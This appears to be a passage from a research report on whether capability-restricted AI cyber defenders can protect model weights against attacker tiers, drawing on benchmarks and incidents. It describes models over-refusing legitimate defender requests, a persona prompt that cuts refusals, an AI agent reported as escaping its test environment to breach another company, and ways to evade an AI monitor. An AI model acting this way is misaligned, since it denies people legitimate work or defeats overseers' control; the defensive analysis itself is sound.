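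Even the 9.5-point drop is uncertain. All four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (19, 18, 17 and 7), so the test may have had only 21 tasks. If so, the model completed two fewer tasks after the cuts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would extend the limits of AI hacking ability, but it wasn't trying to make the model harmless. It also argued that open models help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that nobody has reviewed for years.

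That argument depends on how well the released model can defend, but neither Maier nor Constantin reports a test of defence with and without the cuts. Maier describes even the comparison for attack as rare, and suggests that other developers could be asked for the same comparison.

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, gives an indirect clue. Eleven AI agents had an hour to find and fix flaws planted in real open-source software. They got a description of the system and the threats it faced, but were not told what the flaws were, where to find them or how many there were. A repair passed only if it blocked the attacks and the software still worked. The table shows the results beside Moonshot's figures for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of general coding.

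| Model | General coding | Finding and fixing flaws, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.4% | 67.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 65.7% | 45.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2% | 64.2% |

Kimi beats GPT-6 Astra at coding but is 19 points behind it at finding and fixing flaws, as we would expect if the cuts had damaged Kimi's defensive skill. But GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, scored only 42% on CWE-bench even though it is a very capable attacker. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI research on software flaws, reports that GLM 5.3 wrote complete attacks on browser software at close to the rate of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Kimi's low score may therefore have little to do with the missing data. Moonshot could settle the question by running the uncut version on the same tasks.

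### Refusals hit defenders too

A model may also refuse a defender whose request sounds like an attacker's. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests that student teams made while defending live systems in an American college competition. Every request was legitimate, but in 12.2% of cases the models either refused or answered too vaguely to be useful.

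The refusal rate depended heavily on the task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (closing off routes before an attack), 34.3% about analysing malware, 22.7% about assessing flaws, 18.9% about responding to an incident and none about reading logs. If refusals are independent, an AI agent that needs one answer about malware and then one about hardening has a 37% chance of getting both (0.657 × 0.562).

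The models refused more often when told that the work was authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the rest. Removing the mention from those requests lowered the refusal rate to 13.7%. Perhaps the models had learned that people who claim to be security researchers are often lying.

Some prompt wording seems to reduce refusals. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o3 model refused 14.1% of the time when it worked through OpenAI's coding tool, but only 0.37% of the time with a prompt that described it as a cybersecurity expert working on a bug bounty (a reward for reporting flaws). This helps honest defenders, but attackers can use the same prompt.

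These models all date from 2024 or early 2025, so current refusal rates may be very different. The underlying difficulty remains, because attackers and defenders both have good reason to ask "how does this malware survive a restart?"

### How much should a defender be allowed to touch?

An AI defender's permissions can matter more than its skill. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave an AI attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, an hour to collect secrets planted on machines in simulated networks, with and without AI defenders.

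| Defence | Secrets stolen, 6-machine network | Secrets stolen, 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender, limited to one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One defender on every machine, each limited to its own | 0 | 0 |
| One defender with full control of every machine | 0 | 0 |

In the small network, the single defender secured its own web server within five minutes. It had no permission to touch a second server with the same kind of flaw, and the attacker went through that one.

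Thirty defenders with narrow permissions stopped as much as one defender with full control. Using narrow permissions is safer, because anyone who hijacked the defender with full control would control the whole network. With Claude Opus 4.6 defending, the thirty defenders cost $63, compared with $1.31 for the single defender, although a smaller model's costs did not show this pattern.

Limiting an AI's independence mostly slows its response. In an exercise modelled on military networks, a defender took 32 minutes to detect the attacker and another 16 to shut it out. If the defender had needed a person to approve each step in the middle of the night, shutting the attacker out could have taken hours.

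### Keeping the services running

The defenders with perfect scores in the 30-machine network had set the firewalls to reject all connections by default. This kept the attacker out, but it also made every server unreachable for legitimate users.

An earlier experiment in *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters through 23 contests of 15 minutes each between pairs of AI teams. Each team had one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack the opponent's identical machine. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.

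| What counts as success | Share of the 46 teams |
|---|---|
| The attacker gets into the other machine | 28.3% |
| The defender repairs at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| The defender repairs a flaw and all services stay up | 23.9% |
| The same, and nobody breaks in | 15.2% |

Defence succeeds almost twice as often as attack if any repair counts, but slightly less often if the services also have to keep working. That second difference could easily be chance. Fewer than half of the 25 teams that repaired something kept everything running. Some had changed remote-login settings that had nothing wrong with them.

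These contests are a better guide to what to measure than to who would win today. The time limit favoured the defence, people sometimes had to help the agents, and a defender got credit for an uncompromised machine even if its opponent was bad at attacking. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) describes similar contests between different models, in which 40–50% of matches were ties and attackers rarely succeeded. Attacking agents have improved a great deal since then.

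### Can a weaker model do the job?

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tried a small defender called alias2-mini, which shares its name with Alias Robotics, where most of them work. When it attacked a set of simulated networks, it captured none of the 164 secrets, while Claude Opus 4.6 captured 67. But it defended the 6-machine and 30-machine networks exactly as well as Opus did. Securing those machines mostly meant closing connections and removing unnecessary privileges, which takes little knowledge of how to attack.

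The small model, alias2-mini, did much worse in a realistic company network. With no defender, the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines in just over four hours. Against Opus, it took over six in 12 hours. Against alias2-mini, it took over 11 in under five hours. Alias2-mini spotted the attacker sooner, after about 20 minutes compared with two hours for Opus. But it never changed the administrators' passwords, and it later locked itself out of its own computer.

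Opus also made a serious mistake. It changed the administrators' passwords but left the factory password on the monitoring system, which had recorded the commands Opus used. The attacker logged in there and read the new passwords.

In the military exercise, both defenders kept the attacker out of all 15 machines, but alias2-mini had put its firewall rules on the wrong computer. Most of the protection came from strong passwords and limits on login attempts that were already in place, so judging by the result alone would overrate the model. Each of these results comes from a single run, and the researchers wrote the instructions for Opus, so a small model might improve with better instructions.

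A cheaper model can be only modestly worse at repairing software. On CWE-bench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed 57.6% of the tasks on one attempt at an average cost of 4 cents, while Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 67.1% at $1.85. With four attempts, the DeepSeek model produced at least one correct repair for 73.6% of the tasks, but a company would have to identify which repair was correct. The benchmark checks repairs with hidden tests that include attacks on the repaired software. A company without such tests might install the wrong patch.

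The best AI patching also comes from models that most companies can't use. *SoK* grades patching as "expert" for models that developers share only with selected partners, and "capable", one grade lower, for public models.

### Are attack and defence the same skill?

Researchers who say that defenders must learn to hack can make a strong case from the file server. To fix the flaw, the AI has to recognise that a visitor could use it to read private files. It can't just turn off downloads, because people use the server to download files. It also has to test the repair by trying to bypass it, and find every other part of the program with the same mistake. An AI that didn't understand the attack would probably fail at several of these steps.

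If attack and defence were a single skill, models that are better at one should be better at the other by about as much. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2025 on BountyBench's 40 real flaws. An agent had to find a flaw without help, exploit one that the researchers described, or patch one they described, with up to three attempts at each task.

| Model and tools | Find | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
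| o3 with OpenAI's coding tool | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| o3 with a plain command line | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Anthropic's coding tool | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a plain command line | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |

With a good coding tool, o3 patched more than twice as many flaws, while its score for exploiting them rose by only ten points. Claude got better at patching and worse at attacking. A developer may therefore be able to improve an AI's defence a lot without making it a much better attacker. However, the patching scores overstate how well the agents would defend a system on their own, because the agents already knew what was wrong. An agent that has to find the flaws itself, and finds only one in eight, can patch at most an eighth of them.

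DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested both finding and repairing software flaws in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams built automatic systems to search real open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. Together, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. To prove a flaw existed, a system only had to supply an input that triggered it, for instance one that crashed the program. That takes much less attacking skill than using the flaw to take over a computer.

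In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) gave three newer agents the same 209 publicly known memory flaws to attack and to repair.

| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |

GPT-5.3-Codex made 20% fewer successful attacks than GPT-5.5 but only 2% fewer repairs. Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly better at attacking than GPT-5.3-Codex but far worse at repairing. The two skills overlap, but a model can be much weaker than another at one and nearly as good at the other.

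The study also used five software environments with flaws whose solutions had never been public, so the models couldn't have memorised them. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.600 for attack and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.044, but both scored 0.217 for repair. The researchers graded attacks and repairs differently, so comparing one model's two scores is less informative than comparing the models with each other.

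Repairs that looked successful were sometimes incomplete. After a defender had stopped the original attack, another attack worked in 92 of 524 rounds of testing, or about 18%. Some of these rounds took place before the defender had finished its work, but the results still support the claim that defenders need to attack their own repairs or have someone else do it.

The single-skill argument is weakest for attacks that don't use software flaws. In the company network where alias2-mini failed, an attacker facing no defender got everywhere with default passwords, reused passwords and ordinary administrative tools. A defender could have stopped much of this by changing every default password, without knowing how to write an exploit. Defenders also start with advantages unrelated to skill, such as administrator access, a map of the network and the right to change it. The argument is much stronger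 for unknown software flaws (zero-days), which someone has to find before the attacker does. Restricting an AI's attack skill therefore probably does little harm to its routine security work but makes it much worse at finding zero-days.

### Giving vetted defenders the stronger model

One reply that accepts much of the single-skill argument is differential access. If good defenders need attack skills, a developer can give those skills to defenders it has checked and withhold them from everyone else. Depending on how dangerous the model is, the developer might promote it to as many defenders as possible, limit it to those who pass identity checks, or let only a handful use it.

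Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Heldt and colleagues used Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's cyber-access programme, to test GPT-6 Sol.

Such programmes could reduce refusals, because a developer can check who owns an account and record what they do with it, while a model can't tell from a message whether the sender works for a hospital. But access alone doesn't guarantee better work. In the five nonpublic environments, a system reached through Daybreak Blue scored 0.133 for attack and 0.200 for repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.133 and 0.233. These scores don't compare the same model with and without special access, so they can't show how much the programme helps.

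The head start may also be short. Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, and GLM 5.3, which came close to it at attacking browsers, was available to everyone by August. Four months may be long enough for a large software company to repair its products, but a hospital with two technicians might not install the updates in time. The hospital is also less likely to pass the checks for direct access to the restricted model. The developer could instead give the model to a security firm that works for many hospitals.

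Approving more organisations lets more defenders use the less restricted model, but it also makes misuse more likely. A criminal could steal an approved user's login, or a dishonest employee could abuse their own access. Moonshot can't limit Kimi's open weights to approved organisations, because it can't check who downloads them or take them back.

Differential access gives some defenders a less restricted AI, so it doesn't show that a restricted one is good enough. A company could, however, use both. It could run the less restricted model on an isolated copy of its systems, where the model could look for flaws and attack its own repairs. People would check the patches and install them. The restricted model could watch the live network, with permission to block connections and change passwords. This would keep the most dangerous skills away from the real systems, but the restricted model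 would still have to deal with any intruder who used a flaw the other model had missed.

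## Can a restricted AI defender be rated against each tier?

A company can rate only its whole defence against a tier, not the AI model that forms part of it, because the same model can protect one system and fail to protect another. The small model alias2-mini kept an AI attacker out of two simulated networks but lost most of a third network. More generally, RAND says that investing more against one category of attack doesn't make up for gaps against another.

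### What does a rating have to state?

A rating needs seven parts. The table fills them in for a hypothetical AI developer that wants to protect its model weights from crime syndicates.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| System guarded | The servers that hold the weights, and every account that can reach them |
| Defender's permissions | May read logs, install tested patches, cut connections and suspend accounts for up to an hour; may not open the weights, delete logs or change the limit on outgoing data |
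| Human and physical measures | All of RAND's SL3 measures, a hardware limit on outgoing data, and someone on call who answers within ten minutes |
| Attacker tier | OC3 crime syndicates; insiders need a separate rating |
| Attacker's AI | Any model that outsiders could download or rent in December 2026, without its safeguards |
| Period | Six months, and up to ten operations |
| What counts as failure | A thief copies enough of the weights to run the model, or the defender wrongly shuts staff out for more than four hours |

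The developer could then claim that each operation has at most a 1% chance of getting the weights, which limits the total risk from ten operations to at most 10%. The developer would also need a separate figure for how often the defender wrongly shuts staff out, and evidence for both figures.

"Limited permissions" is too vague for the second row. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) borrows a more precise method from the regulation of self-driving cars, which may drive themselves only under stated conditions. It defines each permission by the assets the AI may act on (A), when it may act (T), the sensitivity of the data involved (D) and the response it may take (P). The AI's permissions form a subset of A × T × D × P. With five kinds of asset, three time windows, three grades of sensitivity and seven responses, a company would have 315 combinations to allow or forbid. In the paper's example,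 the AI may isolate a machine that no customer depends on but may never cancel every password in the organisation.

Kang and colleagues also want companies to estimate the probability that a qualified person can override the AI in time, using records of how quickly staff respond. Promised human oversight does little good if the person on call usually takes an hour to answer at 3 a.m. The researchers tried their method only on invented incidents, so they haven't measured whether it makes a real company safer.

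One of those incidents shows why the last row of the table includes mistakes by the defender. An AI sees a server renaming files in bulk, takes this for ransomware and cuts the server off, which takes down a service that customers rely on. The server was carrying out a large file transfer that staff had approved but nobody had included in the AI's permissions. A hospital would have to take such a failure very seriously, since losing access to patient records could do as much harm as a break-in. *BlueSTAR* (2026), which describes an AI defender for networks that include industrial equipment, proposes a score that covers the attacker's reach, the attacker's success in achieving its aims and the damage the defence itself causes. The score weights these by the organisation's priorities.

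A rating can no longer sensibly list the attacker's AI as "none." Google's researchers warn that defenders should expect AI to play some part in future attacks, according to Cybersecurity Dive. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a public list of 289 reported attacks in which the attackers used AI or probably did. AI did some of the attack work in 13 of the 80 cases from 2025 (16%) and in 79 of the 177 from 2026 up to mid-November (45%). The list leaves out attacks that nobody noticed or wrote about, so the true shares may differ.

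Ratings also need an end date. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved its Zero Energy range. A restricted defender probably needs an earlier end date than an unrestricted one. If a company deliberately keeps its defender at a fixed level of skill while attackers move to a better model every few months, the attackers will pull ahead. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that contests between AI attackers and AI defenders will stay informative because better models help both sides, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a defender whose skill is held fixed.

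### Which attacks can an AI defender act on?

RAND's list of 38 attack vectors can be used to estimate how much of a defence an AI could provide. The sorting below is not RAND's, and some placements are debatable.

| What an AI defender can do | Attack vectors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Close the route or block attackers who use it | Known flaws with a patch; known flaws without a full patch; individual zero-days; tricking employees; guessing passwords; exposed passwords; widening stolen access; encryption flaws in the login system; code flaws in the login system; wrong settings; forgotten copies of the weights; weaker alternative logins; flaws in machine-learning software; prompts that make a model run code; two ways of copying a model through its answers; outside code in the company's software | 17 |
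| Limit the damage or spot signs of an attack | Large stocks of zero-days; deliberate backdoors in the login system; stolen master secrets; tampered machine-learning components; digital access to isolated networks; compromised services and equipment; suppliers that hold company information | 7 |
| At most help people detect the attack | Seven kinds of physical access, from planted devices to military takeover; five kinds of human intelligence, including bribes, extortion and planted employees | 12 |
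| Almost nothing | Side-channel attacks; wiretaps | 2 |

An AI defender can act directly on 17 of the 38 vectors, or 45%. For the 12 physical and human vectors, it can notice from door records that somebody entered the server room at night, but a guard still has to go there. Side-channel attacks and wiretaps are harder to detect, because someone who only listens may leave nothing in the logs.

A restriction on attack skill matters for far fewer vectors. In roughly six of the 17, the defender has to find something nobody has reported yet: individual zero-days, the two kinds of flaw in the login system, flaws in machine-learning software, prompts that make a model run code, and problems hidden in outside code. The other 11 mostly call for routine work, such as installing patches and finding passwords left in a public file.

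These counts don't show how much protection the company loses, because an attacker needs only one complete path to the weights. Even if a defender handled 37 vectors perfectly, an attacker could still steal the weights through the remaining one, and capable attackers will look for a path that the defender can't see.

AI defenders can do less to protect algorithmic insights than to protect model weights. In the list by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, 25 of the 44 attack vectors against algorithmic insights (57%) involve physical access, human intelligence or unusual access to data, such as surveillance from outside the building. For model weights, those categories contain 15 of 38 vectors (39%).

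### How does the answer change from tier to tier?

The table assumes that the company has also adopted RAND's measures for the matching security level. The "evidence" column covers only the AI's contribution.

| Opponent | What a restricted defender contributes | What the restriction costs | What else has to work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Repairs known flaws and finds careless mistakes | Little, unless the model refuses ordinary requests | A second step at login, backups | Fairly good |
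| OC2 | Patches quickly and blocks intruders | Mostly time, if people must approve each step | Someone on call; limits on what one break-in exposes | Moderate |
| OC3, syndicate | Connects small signs of an intruder | Misses zero-days and unfamiliar methods | People or a stronger model to look for unknown flaws | Mixed |
| OC3, insider | Flags unusual copying | Little in skill; more if it can't see staff activity | Few people with access; two-person approval | Weak |
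| OC4 | Catches careless steps and slows the attack | Possibly a great deal against a stronger AI | Hardware limits, trusted suppliers, vetted staff | Very weak |
| OC5 | Nothing that a company should count on | Unknown | Isolation and government help | None in public |

Amateur attackers (OC1) depend on the defender's mistakes, and an AI doesn't need much attack skill to find those. AISI used AI models to examine its own cloud systems and found several incorrect settings. The results were clearer and more useful when its engineers built a proper test or worked alongside the AI. A restricted model with a competent person is therefore probably enough for this job, as long as the company first checks that the model doesn't refuse its normal requests.

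However, a rating against OC1 may soon cover fewer real attackers. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of the model's 12 successful attacks on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. At that price, OC1's budget of $1,000 would pay for 20 runs. The test was easier than attacking a real company, because the model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching and a setup error gave the model a head start. But if amateurs get an equally capable model without safeguards, many of their attacks will exceed OC1, and a company that prepared only for OC1 won't be ready for them.

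**OC2.** In November 2026 Google described what it believes is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. According to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), the hackers' system compared widely used software before and after each security update. It worked out which flaw the update had fixed, wrote an attack and launched it against machines that hadn't installed the update. The attack stole data from French media, entertainment and education websites. Google didn't name a group or a state. The attack seems closest to OC2 because it targeted any machine with the flaw rather than pursuing a chosen victim for months.

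A restricted defender could do well here. The software's maker has already written the repair, so the defender only has to test and install it before the attack arrives, which requires little knowledge of hacking. Suppose the attackers need one day to turn an update into an attack. A defender that installs updates within three hours will be in time, but one that has to wait until Monday for a manager's approval may not be, however skilled it is. Limits on independence can therefore weaken a defender more at OC2 than limits on attack skill. A reasonable compromise is to let the AI act immediately when staff can easily undo the action, and to require approval for other actions.

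Fast patching doesn't help against zero-days, though. Google counted 22 that attackers used in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. An accurate OC2 rating therefore has to include limits on what an intruder can reach after getting in. Otto reports that the automated tools give up stealth for speed and leave obvious traces, which a monitoring AI may be able to spot even if it has little hacking skill.

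**Crime syndicates (OC3)** can spend months on one victim and change their methods when something fails. They can also move quickly when they find an opening. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a financially motivated attacker whose AI agents stole thousands of other organisations' logins. A defender that had to wait until morning for approval would have acted too late.

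There is some evidence that AI monitoring helps against more complicated attacks. *BlueSTAR* combines fixed rules, which respond to clear signs of an intruder, with a language model that connects weaker signs from different machines. In tests on live networks, the language model contained attacks that the rules could not, and it didn't interfere with the rules' response to attacks they already handled. The system worked only because other software first picked out the relevant events from the raw logs, which are too large and noisy for a language model. A company that feeds raw logs to a good model might get much worse results.

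However, alias2-mini failed in a realistic company network. One contest doesn't prove that a small model would fail against a real syndicate, but it is a good reason not to claim an OC3 rating based on easier tests. A plausible OC3 defence would also need a less restricted model, or skilled people, to look for unknown flaws.

An OC3 insider who is allowed to open a file doesn't need to hack anything, so a defender's lack of hacking skill hardly matters. The difficulty is telling theft from ordinary work. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees who each work 250 days a year, and the AI wrongly flags one employee-day in 1,000. It will raise 500 false alarms a year, so if there is one real thief, almost every alarm will be false. If the AI were allowed to suspend accounts on its own, it would lock out about two innocent people every working day.

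The company therefore needs people to investigate the alarms, and measures that work without detection, such as requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights. It also has to consider the risk from employees who run the defender. Kang and colleagues want operators to have at least two independent ways to halt an AI defender in case it malfunctions. A dishonest administrator could use one to switch it off just before a theft. Halting the AI should alert someone else and leave the other protections in place. The contests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues involved intruders, not employees with permission to be there, so even a perfect score would not support a rating against insiders.

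### What happens when a state attacks the defender itself?

An OC4 attacker has a hundred people and a year to find a way in. The AI defender may be one of their best targets, since it reads logs from many machines, may hold passwords that give broad access, and influences which alarms people see.

A state could attack the defender through its suppliers. The dig.watch article *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks* reports that attackers are already compromising the software components and connectors that AI systems depend on. Google warned that intruders could then use a company's own AI to explore its network and steal data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that even without an intruder, an internal AI tool with broad access can reveal secrets to employees who aren't supposed to see them.

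A state could also obtain a copy of the defender and practise against it. Suppose the defender notices 90% of the methods an attacker might try. An attacker who picks a method at random and uses it on the real network will probably get caught. With a copy, the attacker can first try 20 methods in private. If the defender's chances of noticing each one are independent, the attacker has an 88% chance of finding at least one that it misses (1 − 0.9²⁰). Even an honestly measured 90% detection rate is then almost irrelevant. If the defender is an open-weight model, the attacker doesn't have to steal it, although the company's own settings would still be secret.

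Unrestricted defenders have these problems too. The best protection is to keep the theft difficult even after the defender fails. A hardware limit on outgoing data does this, as long as the AI can't change it. Decoy files and a second monitor of a different design also help, because an attacker can't learn from a copy of the main defender where the decoys are or what the other monitor will detect. Narrow permissions help as well.

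The restriction is a disadvantage if the state has a stronger AI with no safeguards. That AI may find flaws that the defender would never discover and attack faster than people can respond. States are interested in such AI. Otto mentions a group linked to China that was building an automated attack system, probably for spying. Booz Allen cites reports that suspected Chinese state actors had used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. Neither account measures how well an AI defender, restricted or not, performs against such an operation.

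The nearest thing to a test is the military exercise in which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' defenders kept an AI attacker out. The exercise imitated a state's operation, but the attacker had no bribed employees or tampered equipment, and ordinary precautions already in place were mostly responsible for keeping it out. A company could cite the exercise as evidence about one part of an OC4 operation, but not to justify an OC4 rating.

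At OC5, the rating depends almost entirely on isolation, hardware, suppliers and staff. Thiergart and colleagues say some requirements in their draft approximate what governments can do, because private methods may not be enough. RAND's analysis mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights secretly. A company will find its weights much harder to protect if its own country's intelligence services are willing to use their powers against it. An OC4 or OC5 rating should therefore specify whether it covers the company's own government.

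At this level, an AI developer has the unusual option of guarding its weight store with the model kept there, one of the strongest in the world. This would narrow the gap with a state's AI. But developers restrict defenders because they aren't sure they can trust such a model with so much access, and here the model would be guarding its own weights.

### Rating the level or rating the gain

A company can ask whether its defence is good enough against a tier, or how much the AI improves that defence, and the answers can be very different. Suppose one company stops 60% of OC2 operations without an AI defender and 90% with one. The AI has cut successful attacks by three quarters, but if the company faces five independent operations a year, it still has a 41% chance of at least one break-in. If another company's AI raises the share it stops from 99% to 99.5%, the AI has contributed less, but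 that company's customers are much safer than the first company's.

Someone deciding whether to buy an AI defender needs to know how much it improves security, while a customer or regulator asking whether the weights are safe needs to know the resulting level of security. A vendor can easily obscure the difference by advertising that its product "blocks 75% more attacks" without mentioning how many still get through.

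To measure how much a restriction weakens an AI defender, testers should run the same attack against the same system three times, once with no AI defender, once with the restricted one and once with an unrestricted one. The company network test in Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' study comes close to this, although alias2-mini is a smaller model, not a deliberately weakened version of Claude Opus 4.6. In the single attempt, alias2-mini did no better than having no defender, while Opus saved five machines. That is a clear gain, but the company still lost six machines, so its network was hardly secure.

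It is easier to measure how much an AI defender improves security than how secure the result is, because testers can compare defences without being as good as the attackers in the tier. But an improvement against weak testers may not carry over to strong attackers, and could even be a loss against them. An AI with administrator access to every machine might stop most of the amateurs and criminals who attack a company, but also give a state a single target that controls the whole network. The company would then be safer from OC2 but more exposed to OC4, so it should estimate the improvement separately for each tier.

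### Is restricted AI enough for rogues but not for rival states?

One common view is that restricted AI is good enough to defend against rogue actors (criminals, terrorists and AI systems that have escaped control) but not against rival states.

There is a good case for rating a restricted AI defender against each tier. By RAND's scores, only 15 of the 38 vectors have more than a minimal chance of working for an OC2 operation, compared with 37 for OC4. A lone criminal can't tamper with a server at the factory or place an agent on the staff. Criminals also mostly have to use commercial models with safeguards or open-weight models that are some months behind the leaders, while a powerful state could train its own. Many criminals will move on to another victim if a company is hard to rob, but a state that wants one particular model can't get it elsewhere.

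But some rogue actors are more capable than this suggests. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reports Google's warning that AI is giving attackers with few resources the reach of a state. That view is least convincing for AI systems that escape control. Booz Allen describes an incident from July 2026 in which an AI model found previously unknown flaws, escaped from its test environment and broke into another company's live network. Otto identifies the model as an OpenAI agent and the victim as Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The agent used the skill that developers are most likely to remove from a restricted defender. If the rogue is a leading model, a restricted defender will face a more skilled opponent.

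The view also exaggerates how much restriction matters against states. Many state operations are routine scans, which a restricted AI can help stop by installing updates. Others use bribes or wiretaps, which even an unrestricted AI can't stop. Restriction matters most when a state attacks through unknown software flaws, and a company can then get some of the missing skill from a stronger model that works on an isolated copy of the system.

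The view is therefore roughly right about the weakest and strongest operations but unreliable for OC3, where many of the most dangerous criminals belong. A restricted AI inside an otherwise sound defence is probably enough against OC1 and most OC2 operations that use known flaws. Whether it is enough against OC3 depends on who looks for unknown flaws. Calling an attacker a "rogue" doesn't tell a company how much protection it needs, because an escaped AI might be as good as a state at breaking into software but no better than an amateur at getting into a locked building. The company would then need strong protection against software attacks and could spend less on physical security.
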